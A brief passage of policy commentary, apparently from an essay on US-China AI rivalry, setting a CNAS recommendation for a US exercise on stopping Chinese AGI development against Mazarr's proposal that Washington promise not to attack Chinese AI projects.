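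CNAS also recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Mazarr proposes that Washington formally promise not to attack Chinese AI projects. If Beijing learned of such an exercise, it would have good reason to doubt the promise.
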